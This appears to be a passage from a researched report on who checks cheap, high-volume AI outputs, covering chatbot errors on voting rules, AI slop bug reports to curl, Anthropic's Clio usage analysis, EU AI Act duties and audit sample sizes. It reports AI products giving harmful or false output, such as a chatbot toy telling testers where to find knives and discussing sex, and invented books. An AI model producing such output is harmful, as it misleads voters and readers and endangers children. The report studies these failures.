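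The feature's earlier history shows that errors get fixed when the people they misrepresent notice and complain. In 2025 Apple's model produced false news summaries under the names of the BBC and the New York Times, and Apple turned off summaries for news apps. It left them on for personal and work messages, where errors are harder for the sender to notice because the summary appears only on the recipient's phone.

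### Chatbots on voting rules

An error about voting can do more harm than one about a museum, because a voter who believes the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested what chatbots told people.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the inputs were much closer to real use than SimpleQA's. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics contained wrong or outdated information, but only 5.9 percent could lead a voter to make a mistake, such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained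 such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports an earlier test. In June the researchers asked six freely available models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which firms use to build a model into their own software. A language model compared each answer with one the researchers had compiled from official sources, and seven analysts then graded it. Of the English answers, 29 percent fell short. Most of those were correct but left out something a voter would need. About 12 percent of all English answers were wrong or outdated and could mislead people about how to vote.

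De la Fuente and colleagues caution that developer interfaces may lack the election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products. People who use the companies' own apps and websites may therefore get better answers than those in the test. But a firm that builds a cheap service on a developer interface may get the model without those safeguards, and its customers may not know this.

The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, and the worst, Meta's Muse Spark, 61 percent. Muse Spark was tested through Meta's consumer chatbot, so using a consumer product does not guarantee good answers, but its score is only roughly comparable with the others because the procedure was different. The researchers asked each question only once and chose states with changing or disputed rules, where errors are more likely.

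A provider that tested only in English would miss two problems with Spanish answers. All six models did worse in Spanish, with accurate and complete answers falling from 71 to 55 percent overall. Gardner found that 32 percent of voting answers in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

Some other tests found much higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. According to Anchor Change, a newsletter, the research group Demos got misinformation in response to 34 percent of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. The tests used different questions and different definitions of an error,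 so their rates do not show which election got worse answers. The newsletter's author suspects, however, that AI companies gave the Scottish election less attention than the American midterms. If so, the providers' own testing leaves out small elections, as it would other uses with few users.

By the break-even rule, at 42 cents per review and an error rate of 5.9 percent, reading every answer about voting logistics would probably be worth the cost if misleading one voter did more than about $7 of harm. Reviewing answers during a live chat is impractical because it would delay replies, and 30 seconds is too little time to check election law. But voting questions repeat, so answers could be checked in advance. Seven of de la Fuente and colleagues' questions were the same in every state, so 350 checked answers would cover those seven for the whole country. One person spending an hour on each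 would finish in about nine weeks. County differences and changes in the law would add work, but the cost would not grow with the number of people who ask.

For the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 results. The guides named no congressional district in 48 percent of cases and the wrong one in 22 percent of the rest, so about one guide in nine told voters to consider candidates they could not vote for. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, although both companies have partnered with Democracy Works to supply election information to their chatbots.

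### Errors that other systems reuse

Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites that appeared to be AI products. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put the county in the wrong district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The man who runs the site told the reporters, "I'm just a guy with a laptop", and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him.

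He corrected the page after the reporters contacted him. Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, and OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT handles such requests. The article appeared at the end of October, days before the vote, so the corrections came too late for anyone who had already used a guide to vote early. They also depended on reporters having the time to trace individual errors to their sources, which nobody does for most chatbot answers.

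The original error need not come from AI. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) recounts how the firm Wedgewood Polls began publishing invented survey results in June. Major poll aggregators picked up the results, and AI services used them in answers about 15 races. On 15 October, the firm shared raw data with the aggregator FiftyPlusOne, which examined the data and asked for an explanation. The deception ended on 20 October, and another aggregator then removed 17 of the polls from its averages.

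An LLM judge like Oumi's would not have caught this. It checks whether the cited source supports a claim, and Wedgewood's publications did support the false claims. Someone had to look at the survey data itself to discover the fraud.

Errors last longer once they enter training data. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences included machine-translated portions. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in languages with few speakers. The magazine describes a loop in which translation systems learn from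 faulty pages and then produce more faulty text.

Evidence from an actual training set makes the loop more plausible. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a public collection of web text in 101 languages that Google researchers assembled to train mT5, a model that can translate. At least 29.8 percent of the documents (42,765) were machine translations, judging by web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic language versions of the same site. Another 21.9 percent were in Hebrew, which software had mistaken for Yiddish.

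The test shows that a developer could train on mC4 for years without anyone having looked at what its Yiddish documents were. Google released the collection in 2020, and the Yiddish analysis appeared in August 2026. The test identifies where the text came from but doesn't measure its quality, and some of the translations may be perfectly readable. It also doesn't measure how much the bad ones damaged any particular model.

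Only people who read the language can notice the problem, and they may be few and unpaid. The English Wikipedia has many more editors and has adopted stricter rules. Since August 2025 its editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for rapid deletion, and in March 2026 it banned using language models to write articles, except to translate from other editions. Those rules do not fix the articles in smaller editions, and deleting a page does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

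### Reports that cost more to read than to write

Sometimes people send AI output without checking it, and the recipient has to check it instead. A well-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs inside phones, cars and televisions. Its security team used to pay anyone who reported a genuine vulnerability. When language models made plausible reports easy to produce, some people began sending reports they had not verified.

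In *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, July 2025), curl founder Daniel Stenberg described the burden of handling security reports. About two arrived each week, and each occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only about 5 percent were genuine. At that rate, the team worked 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability it found, and some members had only about three hours a week for the project.

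A false report takes its sender a few minutes and almost no money in tokens, and a successful one could earn a reward, so even a tiny chance of being right makes a report worth submitting. This is an unusually clear case of the externality in the message-sorting example, because the people who bear it know exactly how many hours they lose.

Stenberg classified about 20 percent of the reports as AI slop, his term for worthless AI-written text. Since 95 percent of all the reports were not genuine, most of the bad ones were not obviously written by AI. He suspected that AI was involved in some of these too, but he also thought that people were writing worse reports themselves, so not all of the increase in wasted time can be attributed to AI.

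The team noticed the problem immediately but took a long time to solve it. Stenberg dates the decline to the second half of 2024. LWN, a free software news site, lists the remedies he tried. He required reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 31 January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

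The number of bad reports then fell sharply, but the team's workload did not. In *The pressure*, written later in 2026 on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg says that since about March the team has received detailed reports of much higher quality, at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate. If each takes as long as before, even the quickest reports add up to more than ten hours of work a week, and the team now has to write fixes and public warnings for many of them. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication in a single release, a record for the project.

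These reports do a great deal of good, since each confirmed one leads to a repair in software with perhaps 30 billion installations. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says that even before the rewards ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But the case suggests that better models may not reduce the work of the people who check their output. Useless reports take time to dismiss, but correct ones also take time to confirm and then create more work, and curl's staff has not grown to handle it.

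### A teddy bear and a reading list

The next two failures would not have taken much skill to find. Each passed through a chain of several firms that could have checked for it, but none did, so it reached the public.

In November 2025, U.S. PIRG, an American consumer group, published tests of toys that talk to children through AI chatbots. Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety review, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales of the bear before the end of the month.

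The repair came within days of publication, but only because outsiders had patiently tested the toy and recorded its replies. A parent who heard one odd remark might put it down to chance. PIRG's testers also talked to the toy for longer than a quick product check would, and the worst replies came late in the conversation. A manufacturer that tried only the first few exchanges would conclude that the toy was safe.

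In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both carried a summer supplement with a reading list of 15 books, mostly attributed to well-known living authors. Ten of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used a chatbot to compile the list and had not checked it. King Features, which sells ready-made pages to newspapers, passed it on to both papers.

Readers noticed within days, when they tried to find the books. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for the printed one, and King Features ended its work with the writer. Looking up 15 titles takes perhaps ten minutes, or about $8 of an employee's time at $50 an hour, a small expense compared with the embarrassment to either newspaper. The supplement was therefore not really too cheap to supervise. Apparently no company in the chain took responsibility for checking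 it because each assumed an earlier one had.

### How the failures compare

These cases differ in how easily someone can notice the failure, whether anyone can undo it and who bears the loss:

| Failure | Who can notice it | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact in a search summary | A user who knows better or reads the links | Usually, if the user has not acted on it | The user |
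| False detail in a message summary | A recipient who opens the message | Mostly, since the original survives | The person misdescribed |
| Skew across many acceptable summaries | Only someone who compares thousands | Developers can change the model, but not past impressions | The group described |
| Wrong voting rule | The voter, perhaps too late | Not after the deadline | The voter |
| Error that becomes a source or training data | Someone who knows the subject or language | On the page, but not easily in trained models | Later users and speakers of the language |
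| Unverified report | The recipient, after hours of work | No, the time is gone | The recipient |
| Unsafe reply from a toy | A parent within earshot, or a tester | For future conversations only | The child |
| Invented books in a newspaper | Any reader who looks for one | Mostly, with a correction | Readers and the newspaper |

The fastest corrections followed failures that anyone could recognise and that embarrassed a named company. The reading list and the teddy bear both led to action within days. The skew in Apple's summaries could affect far more people than a newspaper supplement does, but it is much harder to see, and outsiders cannot tell from a single phone whether it is still there.

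The table also shows why no single check covers the long tail. A person or program that reads single outputs could catch an invented book or a dangerous reply. To find a skew, a reviewer has to compare many outputs from similar inputs, and identifying a false source requires evidence from outside the conversation. curl's recipients already check everything, and they would gain most if the senders had to do some of the work.

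Incident reports are a misleading guide to how common these failures are, because they include only failures that somebody caught and thought worth reporting. Suppose one in ten book lists with invented titles gets into the news, but only one in 100,000 wrongly refused refunds does. Ten reports of each would then represent 100 book lists and a million refunds. A regulator who ranked problems by number of reports would rank the two equally.

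Public incident databases pick up this bias from the news they collect, and they can add their own errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Oumi test, *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*, includes a summary labeled as AI-generated, which says that 9 to 15 percent of search results had incorrect or unsupported answers. Oumi's rates of 9 and 15 percent counted only incorrect answers, and its questions were deliberately hard. Anyone who uses the entry's error rate will apply it to billions of searches that Oumi didn't test.

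## Who monitors today: surveys, provider records and legal duties

Outsiders found most of the failures described so far. Surveys of people who build AI products give a rough idea of how often firms monitor their own systems. The companies that sell the models also have records, which cover thousands of small customers that surveys rarely reach. The law requires monitoring for some uses.

### What deployers report

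DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data and AI, published the results of its 2025–2026 survey in *AI Engineering & LLMs*. In the survey, 41 percent of respondents said they don't monitor AI systems in production. When asked whether they evaluate outputs systematically, about 31 percent said they don't evaluate them at all, 38 percent said they do it by hand and 17 percent said they have automated it.

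These percentages come from very few people. DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics* counts 79 respondents in the whole survey, mostly from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and far fewer seem to have answered these two questions. DataTalks.Club doesn't publish the number of answers to each, but the percentages are all consistent with a total of 29, with 12 people who don't monitor and nine who don't evaluate. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the true share that doesn't monitor could be between about 26 and 59 percent.

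Some of the 12 may also have had nothing to monitor. In the same survey, 21 percent of respondents had no AI system in production, which would be six of the 29. If all six said they don't monitor, only six of the other 23, about a quarter, were running a live system without monitoring it.

A firm that monitors its AI may still not check whether the outputs are right. Almost half of the respondents had built their own monitoring, which DataTalks.Club attributes to a lack of ready-made tools for tracking things like prompt performance and token usage. A shop's token usage would look normal even if its AI told customers the wrong return period.

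Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, cover a narrower group in more detail. They studied agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. They report that 74 percent depend primarily on human evaluation and 75 percent use no formal benchmarks, meaning sets of test tasks with known answers.

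The 74 percent is about 23 of the 31 people who answered that question. They could choose several methods, so the figure is the share who use any human checking, a weaker finding than the paper's summary suggests. The 75 percent is 15 of the 20 interviewed teams. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a product.

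About half of the 31 used an LLM judge. All the interviewed teams that used one combined it with human review. Two of them had the judge score its confidence in every response, sent the low-confidence responses to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. This design is sensible because the sample can expose errors in responses that the judge scored with high confidence.

This design also suits work that justifies the expense. One of these two teams built an agent that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that the cost of running a model was negligible compared with that of the medical professionals or senior engineers whose time it saved. Review adds little to the cost of a job when an expert has to approve the result anyway, but a message-sorting system has no such expert.

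### Why surveys miss the cheapest uses

A survey of deployed systems counts each system once, however many outputs it produces. Suppose nine firms each run an agent that produces 1,000 results a day, and someone reviews every result. A tenth firm runs a tagging system that produces a million tags a day, and no one reviews any of them. Human review then covers nine of the ten systems but less than 1% of their combined output.

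Recruitment skews the results further. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and distributed the survey at events and in online groups for people who build agents. These channels are unlikely to reach the owner of a kitchenware shop who switches on automatic replies in help-desk software. Only 8 percent of the deployed systems in the survey mainly served other software, although product tags and routing labels usually go to other software. Pan and colleagues describe their study as a record of the leading edge, not an estimate of how common each practice is.

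These biases probably make human review look more common than it is across all AI outputs. The size of the overestimate is unknown, because nobody has drawn a random sample of outputs from the whole economy and asked who checked them.

The closest evidence on ordinary teams is in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), for which van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most built products on other companies' models, and many had no specialist evaluation staff. Their methods ranged from organised reviews to "vibe checks", in which someone tries a few prompts and judges the answers by feel. But only three worked on summarisation and one on classification.

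Some of these teams had evidence of failures but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model itself. This weakens the case for a sampled audit. At the kitchenware shop, the audit's main benefit was that someone could correct the instruction behind the wrong return period. If the agent finds ten bad replies but can't trace the cause, the shop learns its error rate but can't yet lower it.

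Large companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms and manual testing took up about three-quarters of the effort. If teams with Microsoft's resources struggled to evaluate their main products, small firms are unlikely to be much better at evaluating their automatic replies.

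Surveys about older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict demand or detect fraud, are less relevant. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners and leaves closer study of generative AI to future work.

It is also unclear how well the available monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine reported on monitoring in a live system. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside academic research and relied heavily on vendors' claims.

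Naveed and colleagues also found that software does much of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alerts and responding to them. The price of an automatic check leaves out a good part of what monitoring costs, because a shop that pays $0.0002 to check each reply still needs someone to read the alerts.

Vendors have the largest data sets. *State of AI Engineering*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, analyses records from more than 1,000 customers that use its software for language models. These customers all pay for monitoring already, so the sample can't show how many firms go without it. In March 2026, 2 percent of the recorded model calls returned an error. Almost a third of those errors, about 8.4 million, occurred because the customer had exceeded a provider's rate limit. Those figures imply a billion calls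 or more that month.

Datadog counts a call as an error when it fails, for example because the provider's server refused it. The frying pan reply would count as a success, since the model returned five well-formed sentences on time. Datadog's customers can pay for quality evaluations too, but the report doesn't include a rate of wrong answers.

### How a provider analyses conversations in bulk

A provider can study small customers without having to recruit them, because their requests all pass through its machines. It cannot have staff read everything, both because there is far too much and because users share private matters. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used a model to do the reading instead. In its research use, Clio worked in five steps:

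1. A small model read each conversation in a sample and extracted features, which Anthropic calls facets. One facet might be a sentence on the task the user wanted done, with private details left out. Ordinary software recorded simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
2. Another program turned each of these sentences into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the conversations into groups. It picks a number of centre points, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups settle.
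3. Clio discarded any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since a description of a very small group could identify someone.
4. A larger model read examples of the summaries in each remaining group and wrote a title and description, such as "explain scientific concepts". A further check removed any description that still contained private information.
5. The model arranged the groups into broader categories, so that an analyst could start with "writing" and work down to particular kinds of writing.

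If several thousand shops used Claude to answer questions about returns, an analyst with access to their traffic might see a group titled "draft replies about product returns" and its share of the sample. The analyst would not see the details of a single case, such as which shop was replying or that the customer was returning a frying pan.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio sorted 94 percent of them into the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 percent expected from random guessing. On a second invented set, about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 percent. An automatic check of 5,000 real conversations found identifying information in about 10 percent of the conversations, 1.5 percent of their summaries and none of the final descriptions.

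Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the method on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about $0.0005 each, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Reading and summarising the conversations accounted for $45 of that. At that rate, analysing a million conversations would cost under $500.

For the cheapest outputs, though, analyzing every exchange would nearly double the bill. The same analysis on GPT-6 Luna would now cost about $18 per 100,000 conversations, while generating 100,000 frying pan replies costs about $20. A provider that only wants to know about common patterns can find them in a sample.

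### What providers look for

Anthropic also used Clio to find people breaking its rules. For this, it changed the procedure to keep the small groups, link results to accounts and let a few authorised employees read conversations its systems had flagged. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Other investigations found people reselling access to Claude, and found a set of accounts using the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

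The spam operation, like the skew in Apple's summaries, was visible only to someone who compared many outputs. A shop that checks its own replies would never see a pattern spread over hundreds of accounts, so only the provider can do this kind of monitoring.

Clio also exposed mistakes in the classifiers Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags with a model's rating of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of how much damage a Dungeons & Dragons character could do. They often missed translations of explicit material.

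None of this checks whether a customer got a correct answer. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio extracts general patterns in how people use the company's products and leaves out sensitive details. A wrong colour tag doesn't break a usage policy, and Clio would put it in a group about tagging products with thousands of correct tags. The group's description would be accurate even though that tag was wrong.

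The kitchenware shop sends its returns policy with every request, so a provider could make better use of the same data by having a model check whether each reply contradicts that policy. Results from thousands of shops might show that an update had made such contradictions twice as common. But the provider would be inspecting its business customers' work, perhaps without their agreement, to find errors that do the provider little harm.

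Clio is also poor at detecting rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds patterns across many conversations and isn't useful for catching a single case of extreme misuse. If one reply in 100,000 tells someone to put a glass dish on a gas flame, a sample of 100,000 might not include one. If it did, the description of that group of conversations would probably mention only cookware.

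### What later versions of the method added

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a trial in which outsiders chose the questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. They received descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied.

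The trial exposed a weakness in this way of measuring errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one, however trivial, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic therefore lets the model answer that there is nothing notable. It also removed all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading groups.

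Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind the numbers. The teams could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and check the answers against the text. But some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Stronger privacy protection can also hide small uses. Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially. This is a reasonable precaution, but it will remove more small uses from the published results. For example, if the minimum rose from 50 users to 500, the results would no longer include a task that 300 people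 give to Claude.

*Urania* (2025), a competing design, would face the same trade-off in another form. It adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that including or leaving out one person's data barely changes the likely results. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts. If the noise typically shifts a count by 20, it hardly matters for a group of 10,000, but a group of 15 may vanish or appear to double.

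The August trial left out business customers. The best public evidence on them is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers thousands of customers who build Claude into their own software. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are actions an agent takes, such as running code or sending a message, and had Claude judge each one from its context. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of cases, and about 0.8 percent of the actions, such as emailing a customer, looked irreversible.

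The 73 percent is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported one who wasn't there. A transcript can contain a message from someone who isn't directing the work, as when a model sorts incoming complaints. The frying pan question might count as human involvement for that reason. But Anthropic can't see what happens after an output leaves its machines, so it misses any review at the customer's end.

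The sample also provides little evidence about the simplest uses. A request to tag an apron or summarise an email may not involve a tool, and the data leave out requests that don't. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering, partly because coding agents take many actions per job. The privacy rules excluded tasks that only a few customers had given to Claude.

Some agents did ordinary office tasks. On Anthropic's ten-point scales, those that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and those that watched an inbox and passed on urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. These are the sort of jobs people hand over and stop thinking about. The risk score is Claude's estimate for a single action, so it doesn't reflect how many times the agent repeats it.

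### Where the provider's view ends

Some customers pay for a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider discards requests and answers once it has processed them, apart from any exceptions in the contract. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with such agreements, from Clio even in safety investigations. A provider can still run a fast classifier on a request while answering it, but if someone discovers a new kind of error a month later, the provider can't search the discarded data for earlier cases.

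These agreements protect hospitals, law firms and their clients, so banning them would also cause harm. Under these agreements, only the customer can keep a record.

Models that run on a phone or laptop, like the one behind Apple's notification summaries, can leave the provider with no record of their use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to track, because the developer doesn't know who is running them unless those users choose to say. In the DataTalks.Club survey, 18 percent of respondents listed self-hosting when asked which services they use. In answer to a separate question, 59 percent said they don't host open models themselves, so up to 41 percent may do so. About 30 percent ran at least some of their AI work on their own premises. The survey had so few respondents that these figures show little more than that self-hosting is fairly common among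 people who build AI systems.

High volume is one reason to self-host a model. Only three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models. One of them did so because paying per request was too expensive at its volume and the company already owned suitable chips. The outputs that are cheapest per unit can therefore be ones the provider cannot monitor. Prices have fallen considerably since those interviews in 2025, so cost may now be a weaker motive, but privacy and legal restrictions on sharing data still apply.

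Internet scans can find self-hosted models that their owners have left open to the public. The scans give security teams a useful minimum count of badly secured servers, but they miss every model behind a working firewall. They also don't show whether the owner reads any of the outputs.

### Which legal duties reach cheap uses

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that requires monitoring of AI in use. Its monitoring duties apply to systems whose purpose it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The supplier of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The organisation using it must monitor its operation, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

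None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, and says the delay allows time to publish technical standards.

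The Act's categories don't depend on how much an output costs. A model could summarise and score a job application for $0.0002, the price of the frying pan reply, and the employer would still have to monitor the system once the rules apply. Tagging aprons will carry no such duty, even at a billion tags a year. The 2024 text also exempts systems in high-risk fields that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, unless they profile people.

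Transparency duties apply to much smaller uses of AI. They began on 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left their substance unchanged. Kovalchuk's *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026) explains that companies supplying certain AI systems must ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic content in a form that software can read. Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026) warns small and medium-sized firms to be ready too.

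AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists a later marking deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who bears it | Applies from | Must anyone check outputs in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure staff understand the AI they work with | Suppliers and users of AI systems | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Suppliers | 2 August 2026 | No |
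| Mark synthetic content for software to detect | Suppliers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | No |
| Disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text | Users of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Monitor stand-alone high-risk systems | Suppliers and users | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Monitor high-risk AI embedded in products | Suppliers and users | 2 August 2028 | Yes |

If the kitchenware shop sold to customers in France, the company behind its help-desk software would probably have to ensure that the reply was labeled as written by AI. Nobody would have to check whether the return period was right. The label might prompt some customers to check the policy themselves.

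The rule on public-interest text comes closest to rewarding review. A publisher does not have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. But having an editor read an article costs at least several dollars and adding a label costs almost nothing, so a site that publishes thousands of cheap articles has a reason to choose the label.

American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, cover even fewer everyday uses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and focus on catastrophic harm. A developer could comply with both laws even if its smallest model misinformed shoppers across the country. A shop that only rents a model is not a frontier developer, so it has no duties under either law.

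Ordinary liability law holds small deployers responsible for errors but does not require them to look for them. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline argued that the correct policy was on another page of the site. The tribunal replied that the passenger had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. He had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which few customers would think to do.

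## Statistical results on checking a small sample

No law requires the kitchenware shop to check its replies, but it could estimate its error rate by reading a small share of them. The number it has to read depends on how rare the errors are, and hardly at all on how many replies it sends.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of outputs are faulty and someone checks *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that all *n* turn out sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens when

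*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When failures are rare, that is roughly 3/*p*. For one failure in 1,000 it comes to 2,995 checks.

If 2,995 random checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, though not that it is zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for software that reads financial documents, and presents it as an illustration, not a universal sample size.

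| Failure rate | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Cost at 42 cents a review | Checks to measure the rate to within about a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $125 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,250 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $12,500 | 999,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $125,000 | about 10 million |

Seeing one failure takes far fewer checks than measuring how common failures are. The last column gives the number of checks needed to reduce the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, to a tenth of the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the figure of 10 million checks to show why plain random sampling becomes impractical for very reliable models.

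A rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to check everything, though. If the shop reads 1,000 replies and finds ten wrong, its error rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. If each error loses the shop $15, reading every reply saves money only when the error rate is above 2.8 percent, so the shop can tell that it shouldn't read them all.

The 95 percent confidence level is a convention, and higher stakes call for more checks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, this regulator needs at least 9,204 clean tests, about three times the usual number. At one in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097, which the paper considers beyond current practice.

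The answer also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition that covers only harmful answers with broader ones that add failures to refuse and gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 percent of its answers, so counting gibberish would add 61,000 failures per million answers.

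### Many small deployments

If a company's assistant answers 3 million queries a month, checking 0.1 percent of one month's answers, or 3,000, gives the company a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries. The check costs about $1,250.

If the same traffic were divided among 3,000 shops with 1,000 queries a month each, every shop would still need 2,995 checks, so it would have to read all of its replies for three months. Together the shops would pay $3.7 million for about 9 million reviews. Much of the difficulty of checking the long tail comes from this division among many owners and would remain even if each reply were worth more.

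A shop that read every reply for one month would know exactly how many were wrong that month, but much less about the next month. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong on average, a shop that sends 1,000 replies a month will have no wrong replies in more than a third of its months.

The firm that sells the help-desk software could instead pool the shops and read one reply from each. Those 3,000 checks give a valid estimate of the average failure rate across all the shops. The estimate applies to each shop only if the shops have similar failure rates, which is plausible when they use the same model for the same task with similar instructions.

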